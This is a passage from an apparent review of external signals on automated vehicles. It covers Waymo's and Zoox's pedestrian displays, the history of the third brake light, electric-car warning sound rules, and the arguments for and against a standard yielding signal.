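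The team tested different signals on the roof of Waymo's office to find one that people could understand at a glance and learn easily. According to Powell, the chosen signal appears when the Waymo is already at a stop sign, but not at traffic lights. This is sensible because a signal on a stationary car can't lead anyone to step in front of a car still approaching in the same lane.

Waymo's staff have been less consistent about what the signal means. In 2023 Orlee Smith, a senior product manager, told The Verge that the hardest part was to avoid seeming to tell other people what to do. She wanted a pedestrian to understand that the car was yielding and would not drive off, which is a message about the vehicle's state. Powell gave its meaning as "we see you" and "it's okay to cross", and the second phrase comes close to telling the pedestrian to walk.

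Shifting rectangles can support either interpretation. Giving pedestrians permission to cross is less risky at an all-way stop than in the middle of a block, because other drivers also have to stop there.

Waymo therefore gives drivers a familiar signal and pedestrians a new one. The yellow figure resembles American warning signs for crossings, but Smith accepted that pedestrians would have to learn what the rectangles mean. A walking figure on the front would have been easier to recognise, but it would also have looked more like an order to cross, which may be why Waymo avoided it.

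### Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Zoox, which Amazon owns, had a more basic problem, because the shape of its robotaxi doesn't show which way it will go. The front and rear look identical, and the vehicle can reverse its direction of travel without turning round, according to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025). A guide by Zoox (2025) lists reflectors that show the driving direction. Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car* reports that on the new production version Zoox moved these reflectors to make them easier to see, and made them change colour to distinguish front from rear.

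Otherwise, the vehicle relies largely on lamps that every car has. Amazon says other drivers can tell what the vehicle will do next from its turn signals and brake lights, and Tran and colleagues class its signalling as minimal.

Zoox had considered much more. In 2021 it was testing its own light patterns, and its vehicle had 32 speakers that could aim a sound at a particular person, according to Axios' *Seeking a common language for self-driving cars* (2021). In slides for a 2023 lighting workshop, published by DVN (2023), Zoox also favoured projections on the ground for pedestrians and cyclists. Some of this equipment may be in use, since The Robot Report describes light and sound hardware for communicating with pedestrians on Zoox's test vehicles. But descriptions of the public service Zoox has run in Las Vegas since September 2025 mention little that a pedestrian would have to learn.

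Tran and colleagues found no publicly documented, widely deployed external interface on the robotaxis of the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai, and say that both rely mainly on motion cues. WeRide, another Chinese operator, used an ordinary horn in line with local habits.

The evidence for these descriptions is thin and old. For Baidu, the review cites a 2021 news report about tests in Shanghai; for Pony.ai, a 2019 news report about a partnership with Toyota; and for WeRide, a source from 2020. The companies may well have changed their vehicles since. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that English-language sources cover Chinese deployments poorly, so they could easily have missed a display that Baidu or Pony.ai described only in Chinese.

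### Written messages from Drive.ai and Navya

Drive.ai took the opposite approach to Zoox. In 2018 it ran bright orange vans in Texas, with staff on board and "Self-Driving Vehicle" in large letters on every side. According to TechCentral.ie, panels on the front, back and both sides displayed symbols and messages such as "Waiting for you to cross". Navya, a French maker of driverless shuttles, also tried text, symbols and emoji, sometimes with sounds.

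Neither design became a model for later robotaxis, but that does not mean pedestrians rejected the displays. Drive.ai's panels disappeared when the company closed, and their message had done well in the 2019 survey of company concepts.

### From 29 concepts to 10 deployments

Tran and colleagues counted 29 concepts for external interfaces on passenger cars and 10 deployments. They started with the industry concepts in the 2020 taxonomy by Dey and colleagues, then searched the websites and press coverage of 47 companies for phrases such as "external display" and "vehicle yield signal". They separated patents and concepts from systems that had been used or tested in the real world.

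The concepts varied. Audi proposed a laser that would spell "Stop!" for pedestrians, and the Swiss design firm Rinspeed proposed a car that would project its status or entertainment onto the road. BMW and Nissan designed lights visible from all angles. Toyota's e-Palette had headlamps that looked like eyes, and a small Daimler car could display the weather. Volvo suggested combining directional ultrasound with visual signals.

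Tran and colleagues describe what happened next as a funnel, with designs converging as practicality and safety requirements ruled out the others. Research and concept cars explored a wide range, operators kept to robust devices such as LED domes, light bars and simple sounds, and regulators have written rules for even fewer, mainly covering lamps and colours.

Fewer companies are involved than the count of 10 suggests. The review names seven, and its references add up to 10 only if the four about Waymo are counted separately. Of the seven, Baidu and Pony.ai had no documented interface and WeRide had a horn, which leaves four companies with something new on the vehicle. Two of the four, Drive.ai and Navya, used words and emoji, so expressive designs did reach the road. The range narrowed later, when those displays disappeared and Waymo and Zoox remained.

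In addition, carmakers drew most of the concepts, partly to promote their brands, while technology companies built most of the robotaxis. Waymo did not test and reject Audi's laser or Toyota's eyes. Ford came closer to testing and rejecting a design. It worked with researchers in Virginia on patterns to show that a car was picking somebody up or had recognised another road user, but none of the fleets described here used these patterns.

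The designs that regulators favor also differ from those on deployed robotaxis. Regulators are closest to agreeing on the turquoise marker lamp, which comes from carmakers and standards bodies, but the review does not list it on any of the seven companies' vehicles. No rule described in the previous section specifies anything like Waymo's rectangles.

### How pedestrians respond in the street

Public evidence about how pedestrians respond to these displays is scarce. Only 10 of the 620 publications that Tran and colleagues reviewed covered real-world deployment or on-road testing. Powell said Waymo examines examples from the street to see whether its signal affects people's behaviour as intended, then adjusts it. He said the company had by no means solved the problem. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether people cross sooner when they see the rectangles or whether they notice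 them at all. In the Nottingham campus study, many pedestrians did not notice a display in time.

Most complaints that have reached the press are about problems other than signalling, such as cars failing to yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises the experience of Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist in San Francisco. Fowler would step onto a marked crossing, look at the approaching Waymo and wait for it to stop. In one week he recorded more than a dozen that did not. A signal for cars that have already stopped would not have helped him.

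Waymo's reversing beeps have also drawn complaints. In the CNN report that Tran and colleagues cite for the beeps, residents of Santa Monica say that the robotaxis are "driving them mad". Reversing beeps are familiar and their meaning is clear, but people who live nearby can still hate them.

The Verge suggests that better communication could have helped in some of the San Francisco incidents in which driverless cars stalled in the road and angered emergency crews. That is a reasonable guess, but it concerns information the cars didn't provide rather than a display that somebody misread.

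None of these accounts links a collision or a near miss to an unclear display, but that is weak evidence that the displays are clear. If a pedestrian at a stop sign doesn't understand the rectangles, the pedestrian and the car will probably both wait for a few seconds, and nobody files a complaint about that. To link a crash to the display, an investigator would need to know what the roof was displaying at the time and whether the pedestrian had looked at it.

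### Why so little of the variety reached the road

One explanation for the narrowing is that simple, familiar signals work best. Zoox's turn signals and brake lights and the yellow figure on the back of a Waymo all fit this. Waymo's research also led it to rely first on the vehicle's motion and add a signal only where motion failed, which agrees with most of the experiments on crossing.

The explanation fits the other cases badly. Waymo's signal for pedestrians is simple but unfamiliar, and Drive.ai's clear wording did not last. No operator has published a comparison in which pedestrians on the street did better with a plain signal than with an elaborate one, so it would be an overstatement to say these designs prevailed because they work best.

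Cost explains more, at least for Waymo. Its cars already had a bright display, visible from all sides by day and night, so that customers could find their taxi. Powell described this as fortunate. Adding a message for pedestrians required research and software but no new lamp. A company starting from scratch might have put the signal on the bumper or windscreen.

Waymo has also been cautious about telling pedestrians what to do. Smith said the company did not want its cars to order people about, but she explained this in terms of its role on the road, not liability for crashes. Fear of liability would lead to the same design, and neither her account nor Powell's shows how much it influenced Waymo's choice.

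The influence of lighting law is harder to judge. It clearly rules out some concepts. In 2025, however, Zoox's robotaxi still used conventional signals while operating as a demonstration vehicle with an exemption from applicable federal safety standards. This suggests that federal lighting rules were not the only reason for using conventional signals. Zoox may still not have been free to choose others, because the exemption may not have covered every lamp and state law could still apply.

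Delivery robots are a useful comparison because they meet the same pedestrians. Tran and colleagues list four deployed designs, some of which have eyes, emoji or other expressive displays. Operators would have little reason to keep these faces if pedestrians had no use for them. But a delivery robot is small and slow, so a misunderstanding is less dangerous, and its face is mainly there to make people like the machine, whereas a robotaxi's signal may influence whether somebody steps in front of a car.

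The cases suggest that practical constraints explain the choice of signals better than proven effectiveness does, but both can play a part, because a company facing cost and legal risk will prefer a simple signal that seems good enough. Waymo could test how well its signal works by switching the rectangles off at a random half of its stops and comparing how long pedestrians hesitate, how often they turn back and how often they step out without checking the other lanes.

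## Two earlier signals that became compulsory

Governments have already made the third brake light and the warning sound of electric cars compulsory. Researchers tracked the brake light's effect on crashes for ten years, far longer than anyone has tracked the effect of an external interface. The warning sound is more relevant here because it is meant for pedestrians, and electric robotaxis already have to make it.

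### Fleet trials of the third brake light

The third brake light is a red lamp in the middle of a car's rear, generally higher than the other two, that comes on when the driver presses the brake pedal. In their NHTSA evaluation, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars*, Kahane and Hertz (1998) list several reasons why it might help. Drivers tend to look at that part of the car ahead, and the lamp's separate position makes it hard to mistake for a turn indicator. A driver two cars back may also see it through the windows of the car in between. Nobody had to learn what it meant, because red lamps at the back of a car already meant braking.

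In *Rear-End Collisions Reduced*, Voevodsky (1974) tested an earlier, less familiar design, an amber lamp that showed following drivers how a taxi was slowing down. Over 12.3 million miles, the several hundred San Francisco taxis fitted with the lamp had a rear-end collision rate 60.6 per cent lower than that of a control group.

Researchers then tried the red lamp on three American fleets in the late 1970s. Taxis with the lamp had 36 per cent fewer rear impacts per million miles than taxis with ordinary brake lights in Washington, and 34 per cent fewer in New York. The largest trial, described in *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981), used 5,400 telephone company vehicles, half of them with the lamp. The fleet covered 55 million miles in a year, and the lamp reduced rear impacts by 35 per cent.

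The researchers reported larger reductions, of around 50 per cent, because they counted only crashes in which the driver in front had been braking. About two-thirds of rear impacts are of this kind, so the 53 per cent reduction in the telephone company trial is equivalent to a reduction of about 35 per cent in all rear impacts.

Carmakers had resisted the lamp since the government proposed it in 1981, objecting to its cost and position, according to Automotive Fleet's *Hotline News* (1983). The government nevertheless adopted the rule in October 1983, for cars built from September 1985. Its prediction of 33 per cent fewer rear impacts proved far too high, even though it had better evidence than anyone now has for an external interface, from trials that counted crashes in real traffic and used control groups.

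### How the estimate fell to 4 per cent

Once ordinary cars had the lamp, NHTSA estimated its effect from police records by comparing rear impacts with other crashes, which a brake light should hardly affect. In Florida in 1987, for example, cars from the 1985 model year, mostly without the lamp, had 6,773 rear impacts and 22,959 other crashes. Cars from the 1986 model year had 25,989 other crashes, or 1.132 times as many. Without the lamp, one would expect them to have had 1.132 × 6,773 = 7,667 rear impacts, but they had 7,161, about 7 per cent fewer.

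This method works only for cars of similar age. Comparing the 1986 cars with those from 1980 gives the absurd result that the lamp increased rear impacts by 20 per cent. Rear impacts make up a smaller share of older cars' crashes, probably in part because older cars often go to younger and more aggressive drivers, who have more crashes of other kinds. NHTSA's evaluation of the 1987 data corrected too strongly for age in newer cars and so overstated the lamp's effect. Kahane and Hertz recalculated the effect with records from eight states.

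| Evidence | Period | Reduction in rear impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Three fleet trials | 1976–79 | 34–36% |
| First NHTSA evaluation | Summer 1986 | 15% |
| Second NHTSA evaluation | 1987 | 11.3% |
| Kahane and Hertz | 1986 | 5.1% |
| Kahane and Hertz | 1987 | 8.5% |
| Kahane and Hertz | 1988 | 7.2% |
| Kahane and Hertz | 1989–95 | 4.3% |

The uncertainty range for the last figure is 2.9 to 5.8 per cent. Insurance claims point to a similar effect. Farmer (1996), in *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps*, compared claims for cars from 1985 and 1986 and found 5 per cent fewer rear-end collisions over six years.

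The fall from about 35 to 4 per cent exaggerates how much the lamp's effect faded, because the studies used different data. In the fleet trials, drivers reported their own crashes, while the later evaluations used police reports. The figures from Kahane and Hertz are the most comparable, and they show a statistically reliable drop of about half between 1987 and 1989–95. However, the estimate for 1986 is lower than the one for 1987, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. If the effect came purely from novelty, it should have been greatest in 1986, when the lamp was newest.

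### Why the effect shrank, and why the lamp still paid for itself

Kahane and Hertz suggest that drivers became used to the lamp and paid less attention to it. A lamp stands out from traffic when one car in twenty has it, but not when nearly every car does. The timing fits only part of this explanation, because the effect had levelled off by 1989, when only cars from the last four model years had the lamp as standard. The effect did not reliably fall further as the lamps spread to most cars on the road, so drivers seem to have got used to the lamp well before every car had one.

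Competing lights may also matter. The lamp worked better by day than at night, better away from traffic signals, and generally better where drivers had less to distract them. In 1987 it had prevented a larger share of rear impacts in crashes with three or more vehicles (14.6 per cent) than in those with two (9.8 per cent), and researchers thought drivers were reacting to the lamp two cars ahead. According to *Analyses of five State files*, a chapter of the 1998 evaluation, this pattern later reversed. In Florida, the long-term reduction was 6.5 per cent for two-vehicle crashes and 2.3 per cent for those with three or more. Perhaps a row of red lamps is less noticeable than a single one, though Florida's figures alone can't show that.

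A signal could also seem to lose its effect because the cars used for comparison acquire it. Manufacturers had produced or imported about 4 million third-lamp kits for older cars by mid-1986, and Kahane and Hertz adjusted their estimates for this. The lamp's effect could also have been overstated if drivers had come to depend on it and overlooked cars without one. In that case the gap between the two groups should have widened as the lamps spread, but it narrowed, so this probably wasn't a large problem.

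Even with a reduction of 4.3 per cent, the lamp saved more money than it cost. Kahane and Hertz expected that, once all American cars and light trucks had the lamp, it would prevent at least 92,000 police-reported crashes, 58,000 injuries and $655 million in property damage a year. Fitting the lamps cost about $206 million a year, or $13.60 each for most vehicles. On these figures, a reduction of about 1.4 per cent would have prevented enough property damage to cover the cost. However, the lamp did little or nothing to prevent deaths.

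The government had expected the lamp to cost $6 to $10 in 1994 dollars and to prevent about a third of rear impacts. The lamp cost more and had about an eighth of the expected effect, but the rule was still worthwhile because rear impacts are so common and the lamp is so inexpensive. The lamp also had little potential to cause crashes, because a driver who sees a brake light and slows unnecessarily usually loses only a few seconds.

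### What the rules on electric-car sounds fix

Electric cars make little noise at low speed, which particularly endangers blind pedestrians. UN Regulation No. 138 and the American standard FMVSS 141 both require an artificial sound, but they differ in several respects.

| | UN Regulation No. 138 | FMVSS 141 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed range | Above 0 to 20 km/h | 0 to about 30 km/h |
| While stationary | Optional | Compulsory, unless the car is in park |
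| How a change of speed sounds | Pitch changes | Loudness changes |
| Choice of sounds for the driver | Allowed | Not allowed |

UNECE's *Regulation No 138* (2017), the original UN text as published in the European Union, sets a minimum of 50 decibels at 10 km/h and 56 at 20 km/h. It also sets a maximum of 75 decibels for a car driving forwards, measured 2 metres away. The sound must be loud enough in at least two frequency bands, including one at or below about 1,600 hertz. Manufacturers can otherwise design the sound as they choose.

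The pitch must follow the car's speed so that people can hear whether the car is speeding up or slowing down. Between 5 and 20 km/h, at least one tone must change by an average of at least 0.8 per cent per km/h. Over the whole range, this minimum comes to about 12 per cent, or two semitones, the step from "Happy" to "birth" in "Happy Birthday".

NHTSA proposed a similar rule in 2013 but dropped it because it expected repeated tests to give inconsistent results. As Acoustics Today (2020) explains, the final American standard instead requires the sound to get 3 decibels louder from one speed band to the next. A change in loudness is easier to measure but harder for a pedestrian to interpret, because a car also gets louder as it comes closer. Pitch is a better clue to speed for somebody who can't see the car.

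Blind people's organisations wanted a stronger UN regulation. The World Blind Union's *Concerns on AVAS (Acoustic Vehicle Alerting System) requirements* presented research carried out with the American National Federation of the Blind, which concluded that the proposed minimum sound levels would not make approaching cars much easier to detect. The union also objected that stationary cars could remain silent and that drivers could pause the sound. The UN experts adopted the regulation as a first step and agreed to keep working on these concerns. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment in 2017 removed the driver's pause button.

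Noise has made further changes difficult, because a warning sound reaches everyone who lives on the street, while a light mostly affects people who can see it. The European Commission's *UN R138* (2024) proposed louder sounds at low speed and a compulsory range up to 30 km/h, but would have prohibited the sound above that speed. Earlier that year, the World Blind Union had told the same group of experts that it welcomed optional sounds above the compulsory range, according to the session report attached to ISO's *UN R138* (2024). Louder sounds would help some pedestrians and annoy many residents, so a test of how well people hear them can't settle the question by itself.

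The regulation may need changes for automated vehicles too. UN experts considered a proposal in February 2025 but postponed it until others had agreed on definitions, according to UNECE's *UN R138* (2025). Electric robotaxis already use the sound, and for a blind person it is much more useful than a light band or a walking figure. But it only warns that a vehicle is nearby and doesn't indicate whether the vehicle has detected anybody.

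### Engine sounds and invented sounds

Engine noise is the obvious familiar sound for an electric car to imitate, because people know that it means a vehicle and that its pitch usually rises as the car accelerates. The American law behind FMVSS 141 required a sound recognisable as that of a motor vehicle in operation, according to NHTSA's *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2016). Manufacturers don't have to copy an engine, though, and two makes of car can sound quite different.

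When NHTSA considered changing the standard in 2019, the American Council of the Blind said the sound should be recognisable as a vehicle, and ideally as a car engine. People at the Perkins School for the Blind sent 554 comments, of which 282 used nearly identical wording to ask for clear, consistent and recognisable sounds chosen by a national body. Another 109 asked for a single uniform sound. The comments show a strong preference for consistency, but most did not ask for an engine sound in particular, and the nearly identical wording suggests a campaign rather than hundreds of separate judgments.

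Preferences also don't show which sounds people recognise best, and neither does the 2024 experiment by Dey, Senan and colleagues, which used a bell and a drone. The participants could see the car and already knew what both sounds meant, so the experiment can't show whether a blind person at the kerb would identify an engine-like sound sooner than an invented one.

Engine noise probably has an advantage over the invented sounds of electric cars, at least at first, because someone who hears an unfamiliar hum has to distinguish it from air conditioning, a delivery robot or a passer-by's phone before deciding whether it matters. The advantage may shrink as petrol cars become rarer, since children who grow up with electric cars may find the invented sounds more familiar. Designers of a long-lasting standard should be wary of assuming that today's familiar signals will stay familiar.

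### How many sounds one car may have

The American law allowed manufacturers to provide "one or more sounds" but also required the same sound or set of sounds for every vehicle of the same make and model. NHTSA at first took this to mean that a car could have only one sound for each condition, such as driving forwards or reversing. Carmakers argued that Congress had also allowed drivers to choose from a menu of sounds.

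The carmakers had some support from blind people's organisations. In 2014 the American Council of the Blind and the National Federation of the Blind had joined them in asking for a reasonable number of choices. In 2017 the carmakers recommended a maximum of five sounds per vehicle. They said that no single sound could satisfy every customer.

Two years later, NHTSA went further than they had asked and proposed allowing an unlimited number of sounds, provided each met the standard. It reasoned that the choice should not reduce safety, because every sound would still be loud enough and have the required frequencies. Most comments opposed the change. The American Council of the Blind had changed its position and now wanted uniformity, while the National Federation of the Blind still supported a choice. The Seeing Eye, which represents people who use guide dogs, wanted the same sound from every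 manufacturer.

In NHTSA's *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2022), the agency abandoned its proposal and kept the limit of one sound per condition. Neither side had provided research showing how variety affects safety, so the agency chose caution. It also argued that a manufacturer limited to one sound has reason to choose one that most people like, while a manufacturer with dozens could include obscure sounds for a few buyers.

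In a letter of March 2022, the carmakers and the National Federation of the Blind had also argued that people who disliked their car's sound could already find instructions online for disabling it, and might not bother if they could choose another. NHTSA called this speculative and noted that some people wanted silent cars. That is fair, but NHTSA's own concern about recognition was speculative too. The decision depended mainly on which side had to provide the evidence.

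The limit reduces variety less than it seems to. A pedestrian who meets cars of ten different models may still hear ten sounds, because only vehicles of the same model, year, body type and trim have to match. If each model offered five sounds, there could be 50. The opponents of choice were right that 50 sounds would be harder to learn than ten, but much of their argument also applied to the existing rule. The UN regulation allows drivers to choose, so researchers could test whether blind pedestrians recognise cars less reliably where manufacturers offer many sounds.

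From December 2020, Tesla's Boombox feature let owners play preset sounds or their own recordings through the pedestrian warning speaker, even while driving. The warning and the Boombox sound could not play at the same time. NHTSA began asking Tesla about the feature within a month, and Tesla spent the next year arguing that it complied with FMVSS 141.

In January 2022 Tesla agreed to disable Boombox in drive, neutral and reverse. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-063* (2022) covers 578,607 cars and describes the software update that made the change. Owners could still use Boombox while parked. Tesla maintained that the feature could make a car more noticeable to pedestrians, but accepted that it might obscure the compulsory warning. The company knew of no related crashes or injuries.

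In April, Tesla replaced this recall with another, which covered 594,894 cars according to Justia's *Tesla Model Y 2022* (2022). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-235* (2022) describes how the new recall also covered Summon and Smart Summon, which move the car with nobody in the driver's seat. A pedestrian may need the warning most then, because there is no driver to notice them.

Boombox shows that a software update can easily change a safety signal on half a million cars, and that another can quickly change it back. A car's external display would be just as easy to alter. If regulators standardise a signal, they will have to check it both before and after the car is sold. The case doesn't show that a menu of approved sounds would be dangerous, because every sound on NHTSA's proposed menu would have had the required frequencies and changes in loudness, which a song or an animal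 noise may lack.

### Why a yielding signal is harder to standardise

A brake light shows that the driver has pressed the pedal. An electric car's warning sound indicates that the car is moving slowly or, in the United States, ready to move. The car can give both signals without detecting the people nearby. A signal that means "I am yielding to you" is accurate only if the car detects a person, decides to let them cross and stays stopped until they have crossed. The Leeds collisions, in which the car's headlights flashed whenever it braked, show what can happen if a manufacturer skips those steps.

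A front lamp that came on with the brakes would be a closer equivalent of the third brake light. It would show only that the car was braking, and regulators could define its colour, position and trigger in much the same way. But people could still assume the car was braking for them, especially if they had seen other cars stop just after the lamp came on.

A yielding signal has a further difficulty, because it can be right for one person who sees it and wrong for another. The two earlier signals do not have this problem, since everybody behind a braking car should be ready to slow down and everybody near a quiet electric car should take care.

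Turn indicators are a better analogy than brake lights because, like a yielding signal, they announce what a vehicle is going to do. They aren't aimed at anyone in particular, but they show a direction, so a pedestrian or driver can work out whether the car will cross their path. Giving way has no equivalent direction. Some designs try to supply one by lighting the part of a strip nearest the pedestrian, but this helps less when several people stand close together. Indicators are also reliable only when drivers use them correctly, as the misleading turns in the British and Malaysian experiment showed. Software could use a yielding signal more consistently than drivers use indicators, if it recognised the situation correctly.

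Audible pedestrian crossings tell people when to walk, and blind pedestrians rely on them. Like any traffic light, they have an advantage over a car's signal because they stay in one place and control the other lanes. Even so, someone standing between two nearby crossings may follow the wrong sound.

The rules on electric-car sounds offer regulators a useful compromise, since they fix loudness and pitch but leave much of the design open. This works because different sounds can all warn people that a vehicle is nearby. Yielding signals can vary less, because pedestrians could mistake one manufacturer's yielding signal for another's signal for driving on.

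The brake light is also a reason to discount early results. Trials covering tens of millions of miles overestimated its lasting effect about eightfold, while most experiments on external interfaces involve a few dozen people for an hour or two. A yielding signal could also lose much of its early benefit. A small lasting benefit was enough to justify the brake light, which needed to prevent only a few rear impacts to cover its cost, but a yielding signal would also have to prevent more harm than it caused by encouraging people to step out at the wrong time.

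NHTSA published a plan for evaluating the brake light together with the rule that required it, then kept measuring the light's effect until it stabilized. For a yielding signal, researchers would have to observe whether pedestrians still check the road, as well as count crashes. If the signal makes people cross sooner but look less often at the next lane, years may pass before enough crashes occur to show the danger.

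## The arguments for and against one standard signal

The meaning of a pulsing light is not obvious, so pedestrians have to learn it. Tran and colleagues report that reviews therefore consider standardisation particularly urgent for lights. Learning the signal from one car helps with the next only if both cars use it in the same way. If they use it in opposite ways, the pedestrian may step out in front of a car that is not going to stop. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* calls for full consistency between all versions of a signal. Its scoring system deducts points for the elements that manufacturers would have to agree on, such as symbols, text, timing, colour and sound.

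The best reply to the argument for one standard signal is that different signals may cause pedestrians little trouble. De Winter and Dodou (2022) reviewed the arguments for and against external interfaces in *External human–machine interfaces: Gimmick or necessity?* and found that pedestrians easily get used to a new signal after several encounters. Someone who knows one manufacturer's pulsing strip may also guess correctly what another's pulsing ring means.

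The case for a standard therefore depends mostly on how poorly pedestrians can apply what they learned from one design to another, which none of the experiments described so far measured. The case is convincing for designs that contradict each other. If designs only look different, a standard might spare each pedestrian just the few encounters needed to learn each one. A standard also matters less for signals that use words, because people who can read them don't have to learn what they mean.

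### The risk of choosing too early

Opponents of an early standard point out that no design has proved best. De Winter and Dodou found disagreement about whether a car should give instructions, whether it should use text, and whether its light should be cyan, yellow, orange or purple. Tran and colleagues argue against writing a single design into the rules, because this could rule out options that some places turn out to need. Replacing a poor signal after millions of people had learned it would mean teaching them again, and cars with the old and new signals would share the road for years.

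Supporters can answer that the choice matters little if several designs work about equally well. In a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, described by de Winter and Dodou, a front brake light, a smile, the word "walk" and a moving strip of light all helped people judge when to cross. The video experiment with the bell, the drone and the light band found no detectable difference between the signals. Even if a regulator picked the second-best design, pedestrians would lose little and would gain a uniform signal.

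But the signals in those experiments were always accurate. In the Leeds experiment that included inaccurate signals, flashing headlights led to far more collisions than the light band did. Designs that work equally well in ordinary use may therefore differ in how dangerous they are when they fail, and few experiments have compared failures. The case against choosing a standard now is therefore stronger than it would seem from crossing times alone.

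Waiting to set a standard also has drawbacks. Regulators may soon reserve cyan for marker lamps before anyone has settled what a yielding signal should look like, and people in Waymo's cities are already learning one company's display. Delay still does fairly little harm while robotaxis serve a limited number of cities, but each new fleet makes a later change harder.

In the meantime, regulators could ban contradictory signals. For example, they could prohibit a car that is driving on from showing a light that other cars use to signal that they are yielding. This would require much less evidence than choosing the best design.

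### Deaf pedestrians and shared streets

Another objection to a single signal is that people and places have different needs. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* tested signals in virtual reality with 32 people, half of them deaf or hard of hearing. A cyan strip pulsed as the car slowed and glowed steadily once it had stopped. In some trials a display added the words "slowing" and "stopped", or a standing figure that changed to a walking one. The car also spoke in half the trials. The table gives averages across both groups.

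| Visual signal | Trust (1 to 5) | Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | Time before stepping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | 0.27 | 7.1 s |
| Light | 3.78 | 1.30 | 6.4 s |
| Light and text | 4.30 | 2.12 | 6.0 s |
| Light and symbol | 4.25 | 2.01 | 6.1 s |

People trusted the car more and felt safer when text or a symbol accompanied the light, but they did not step out reliably sooner than with the light alone. Speech also improved their ratings, but only nine of the 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants said they could hear it, and the four who used British Sign Language could not make out the words.

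Accessibility is a better argument for a standard with several parts than for letting cars differ. A spoken message excludes some deaf people, and a light excludes blind people. If each manufacturer could choose its own signal, a deaf pedestrian might meet a car that uses only speech, and a blind pedestrian one that uses only light. Both would be better off if every car used the same combination of light, text and speech.

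The study also gives little reason to design a separate signal for deaf people, because both groups gave similar ratings. The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants did look at the car for longer (4.95 seconds compared with 3.32). This may reflect caution, but they were also about 20 years older on average. A combined signal also has drawbacks. Some participants worried about the noise of several cars speaking at once, and one pointed out that some sign-language users prefer not to use English.

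In *From Passersby to Placemaking*, Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026) argue for adapting signals to the place where they are used. They designed three signals for a shared space in Sydney. Shared spaces remove kerbs, road markings and traffic signals so that pedestrians and vehicles can use the same area, and people go there to stroll or meet friends as well as to pass through. Twenty-five people wearing headsets watched a small driverless pod approach at 7 km/h and stop about two metres away.

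Every version of the pod had a pulsing cyan band, and one had only the band. In the other three, the pod's whole body also pulsed blue, the pod projected waves of light onto the ground, or the paving tiles lit up as it rolled over them. Twelve participants ranked the tiles first, and the group ranked both the tiles and the waves reliably above the band alone, but participants did not feel reliably safer with either.

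People evidently enjoyed a signal designed for the place, at least the first time they saw it. But the experiment doesn't show that the ordinary band works badly there, and all three designs kept it. The results therefore support adding to a common signal more than replacing it.

### Whether vehicles need a signal at all

Some researchers would avoid the problem by giving automated vehicles no new signal, and De Winter and Dodou set out their arguments. Pedestrians decide whether to cross mainly by watching how a vehicle moves, and darkness, glare or sunglasses often hide the driver's eyes anyway. Moore and colleagues found that people hardly changed how they walked even when nobody was in the driver's seat. Extra lights could also distract people or lead them to trust the vehicle too much. And if designers can't agree on a signal after years of work, perhaps they never will, so it may be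 best not to add one.

The worry about distraction is hard to judge. When Cefkin and colleagues tested a car with a light strip in busy traffic, pedestrians often didn't notice the strip. It could hardly have distracted those who missed it, but it couldn't have helped them either. Pedestrians might react differently to a street full of such lights.

De Winter and Dodou list five replies. The first is that a signal can show what a car is going to do before its motion does. In the experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, the signals helped most when they came on 50 metres away, before the car began braking at 35 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers those 15 metres in about a second. During that second, however, the pedestrian can't check the signal against the car's braking.

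Another reply is that people want a signal. In the same experiment, 23 of 28 participants ranked the car without a signal last. Forke and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had met an automated shuttle with a display in mixed traffic. Seventeen said external communication was necessary, eight called it helpful but unnecessary, and five saw no need for it. Only 16 thought it made the shuttle easier to understand or predict, so some people may want a signal even if it doesn't help them much.

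A signal can also convey things that motion can't. Under one proposal, a parked car would warn a pedestrian about another vehicle approaching out of view. In a virtual-reality test by Epke and colleagues, a car displayed "I see you" in response to a pedestrian's hand gesture, and people lowered their hands sooner. Such messages are a good reason to have signals, but they make a standard harder to write because there is more to agree on.

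The two remaining replies challenge the claim that a vehicle's motion is enough. Uttley and colleagues found that pedestrians in a car park looked at the driver in 65 per cent of encounters. In an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues, eye contact made people more willing to cross when the car was slowing or waiting, but had no effect when the car was far away.

A vehicle's motion can also mislead people. Habibovic and Davidsson studied 56 crashes at junctions in Europe and found that in 36 of them the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by wrongly assuming that the driver had seen them. Only 20 of the 56 crashes involved pedestrians, though, and de Winter and Dodou acknowledge that a vehicle that reliably detects people might prevent such crashes as effectively as a signal would.

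The case for no signal is weakest when it goes from saying that most crossings need no signal to saying that none do. The evidence on eye contact suggests that people look for something more when a car is moving slowly and its intention is unclear, and Waymo also found a gap in these situations. Tran and colleagues sensibly ask when a signal is needed, by whom and in what form, rather than whether one is needed at all. They compare the debate with the history of audible pedestrian crossings, which even organisations representing blind Americans once disagreed about. That debate later shifted to which junctions should have them.

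De Winter and Dodou conclude that communicating through a vehicle's movements may require standardisation and training too. Sripada and colleagues showed 1,104 people animations in which a car moved sideways within its lane to indicate that it would stop. Few understood the movement, and many thought the car was avoiding them or had made an error.

### A familiar signal need not be uniform

Discussions of standards often combine the claims that signals should be familiar and that they should be the same everywhere, although a signal can have either property without the other.

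| | Much the same everywhere | Varies |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Red brake lights | Flashed headlights, whose meaning varies by country |
| Novel | Turquoise marker lamps, if regulators agree on them | Waymo's shifting rectangles, which belong to one company |

A familiar signal helps most when a pedestrian first encounters an automated vehicle, and a uniform one helps afterwards, when the pedestrian meets another make of car or travels abroad. If every car uses the same new signal, pedestrians can become familiar with it in time. But if a familiar signal has different meanings in different countries, making it uniform would require people in some of them to unlearn the meaning they know.

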